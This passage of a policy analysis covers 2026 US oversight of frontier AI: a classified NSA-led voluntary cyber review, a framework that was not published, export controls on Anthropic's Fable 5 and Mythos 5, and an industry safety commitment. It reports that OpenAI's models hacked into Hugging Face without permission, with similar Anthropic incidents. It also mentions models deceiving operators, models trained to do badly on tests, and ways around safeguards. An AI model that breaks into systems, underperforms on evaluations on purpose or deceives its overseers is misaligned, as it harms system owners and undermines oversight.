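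For companies that do take part, the Congressional Research Service expects closer cooperation but also more probing questions about training data, model design and red-teaming results. Questions about red-teaming could make the review a route for a developer's own dangerous-capability findings, though only for cyber. The review would not cover a model that gave excellent advice on growing pathogens but was mediocre at hacking, or one that deceived its operators.

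The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress", because he saw no obvious basis in existing national-security law for making companies submit their models. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* presents the same view. Hogue-Spears may be right about compulsory submission, but within two weeks the administration had shown that it could restrict a model without requiring companies to submit it.

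### A framework that few people can read

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the tests and the voluntary framework. According to The Next Web, a White House official said they had met the deadline but declined to disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The tests and thresholds are classified. The White House also decided against publishing the framework, which is not classified.

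On August 4, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia reviewed a text at the White House. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) called it the current draft and said it was unclear whether the framework was final. The official's statement could still be accurate if the agencies had completed a version they expected to revise after talking to companies. Either way, outsiders cannot check whether the agencies did everything the order required.

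Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and argued against governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that smaller developers were also unhappy. They have good reason, since a company that has not seen the framework cannot easily plan for it, while its largest competitors have read it and may have helped shape it.

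Secrecy is easier to justify for the tests than for the framework. Published tests would show foreign governments which hacking skills worry the NSA most, and a developer could train its model to do badly on them. Neither risk would come from publishing how to apply for a review, who will see the model and how the government will protect it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also points out that the final decision rests with an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The director must consult other officials, and several agencies develop the tests together, but the order gives none of those officials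 the power to overrule the NSA.

The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because the order gives none.

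Outside assessors could catch a badly designed test or a wrong score. They would do less to protect a developer in a dispute with the Pentagon, because the centres doing the assessments work under Pentagon contracts. An assessor chosen by NIST or Congress would be more convincing in a case like Anthropic's.

### Two models off the market

The government's first major intervention after the order did not use the new review. In June Anthropic had released one new model in two forms. Fable 5, intended for general use, had extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners.

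The government then issued an emergency export control directive, citing immediate national-security concerns. The directive barred "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary review, access to both models ended for everyone, including Americans. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, gives the date and says Anthropic was working to restore access.

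Export controls let the government require permission before sensitive goods or technology reach foreigners. They can also apply inside the US, because the rules generally treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country. A factory can comply by keeping certain visitors away from a machine, but an AI company serves many people online and seldom knows their citizenship, and some of its engineers are likely to be foreign nationals. That is probably why a restriction on foreigners shut the models down completely.

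The bar on licensing in the June 2 order did not protect Anthropic, which in effect needed a licence under a different set of rules ten days later. The bar applies only to the section that created the voluntary review, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing legal powers. A company could therefore be free to skip the review and still need the government's permission to sell its model.

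Whether the directive was justified depends largely on what officials had found. The Congressional Research Service connects the directive with advanced cyber capabilities. If officials had worried only about what the model could do without safeguards, restricting Mythos 5 would have been enough. The directive also covered Fable 5, the public version, which suggests that they doubted its safeguards. Forlini reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned, which supports this interpretation. An effective way around Fable 5's safeguards would have given anyone with an account much of the capability that Mythos 5's trusted partners had, and that would have been a serious reason to act quickly.

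By July 1 the government was ready to lift the controls, and Kelley and DiMolfetta reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) that both models would return with the Commerce Department's permission. The 19-day suspension ended through negotiation, unlike the supply chain dispute, which was still in court in September.

Anthropic did not object in principle to the government having such a power, and in the same month it called for a law to create one. An emergency directive let the administration act within days, but it left the company's customers with no way of knowing when they would get the models back.

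The episode also weakens one of the main arguments for voluntary cooperation, that companies speak more frankly to an office that cannot punish them. CAISI still had no power over releases, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose permission Anthropic needed to bring its models back. A developer that tells CAISI about an alarming cyber result now has to consider what the rest of the department might do with it. Hiding the result has also become riskier, since a company caught concealing a danger could expect much harsher treatment than one that reported it. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

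### Cooperation after June, and the September commitment

Other developers cooperated with the government that summer without waiting for the framework. Officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and on July 21 Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The companies may have feared that what had happened to Anthropic would happen to them, or they may have been following existing arrangements, since OpenAI had agreed to government testing in 2024 and Google DeepMind had done so in May.

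The cooperation did not prevent a serious incident. In July OpenAI's models hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents involving its own models. The channel built in 2025 dealt mainly with people misusing a model, so it is poorly suited to such incidents. The models themselves broke into computer systems without permission, which involved both cyber capability and possible misalignment.

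OpenAI's staff raised security concerns months before the attack, and the company did not act on them, according to a New York Times report described by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Testing agreements are between the government and a company's management, and do not by themselves give an engineer whose warning has been ignored a way to report it to an agency.

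Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on September 29. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in *AISN #83*, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into systems, and accept independent audits. An independent committee of each company's board would review internal reports on these controls.

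The commitment covers alignment, which is not on CAISI's list of priorities. Meta, which had no announced testing agreement with CAISI, signed it, but Microsoft, which has one, did not. The internal reports would go to a company's own directors, and Duball describes no federal agency with a right to see them. A developer could keep every promise in the document without telling the government that its model had tried to deceive anyone.

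The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Vice President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the commitment as a start.

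In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the joint commitment as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks.

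### Dependence on favour, or a channel that grew

The partnerships may depend on political favour. A dispute over military contracts led to a review of the Energy Department's work with Anthropic, although nobody had accused the company of withholding a test result or misleading NNSA. Lutnick said he trusted Anthropic again because it had done what officials asked. When the administration decided that two models were too dangerous to leave on the market, it used an emergency directive whose limits the company could not read in advance.

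But the testing agreements are strong evidence that cooperation can survive a political quarrel. Commerce kept working with Anthropic less than three months after the president told agencies to drop the company, and it extended the agreements to classified testing. If cooperation depended only on political favour, Anthropic's agreement should have been among the first to end. The number of developers with announced agreements also rose from two to five.

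However, the evidence of growth is mostly about cyber risks. The June order covers only those risks, and the models that officials examined most urgently that summer worried them because of the threat to computer networks. The government's need is also most obvious in cyber, since agencies want to use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems. They have no comparable use for a chatbot that gives good advice about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's usefulness for defence may have protected its cyber testing in a way that would not have helped NNSA's work.

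If CAISI had dropped Anthropic, the British institute and private security firms could have done much of the cyber testing. The NNSA partnership, which is less certain to survive, would be harder to replace because nobody outside the US government could do NNSA's work without access to similar secrets.

On balance, voluntary cooperation held up better in 2026 than its critics might have expected, but it became less voluntary. Companies could still decline to sign an agreement or submit a model. The June directive made the possible consequences of declining more serious, without setting any rule for when the government would impose them. A developer that declined the 30-day review and released a covered model would not have broken the June order, but after what happened to Fable 5, its lawyers would have to plan for an export directive within days of the launch.
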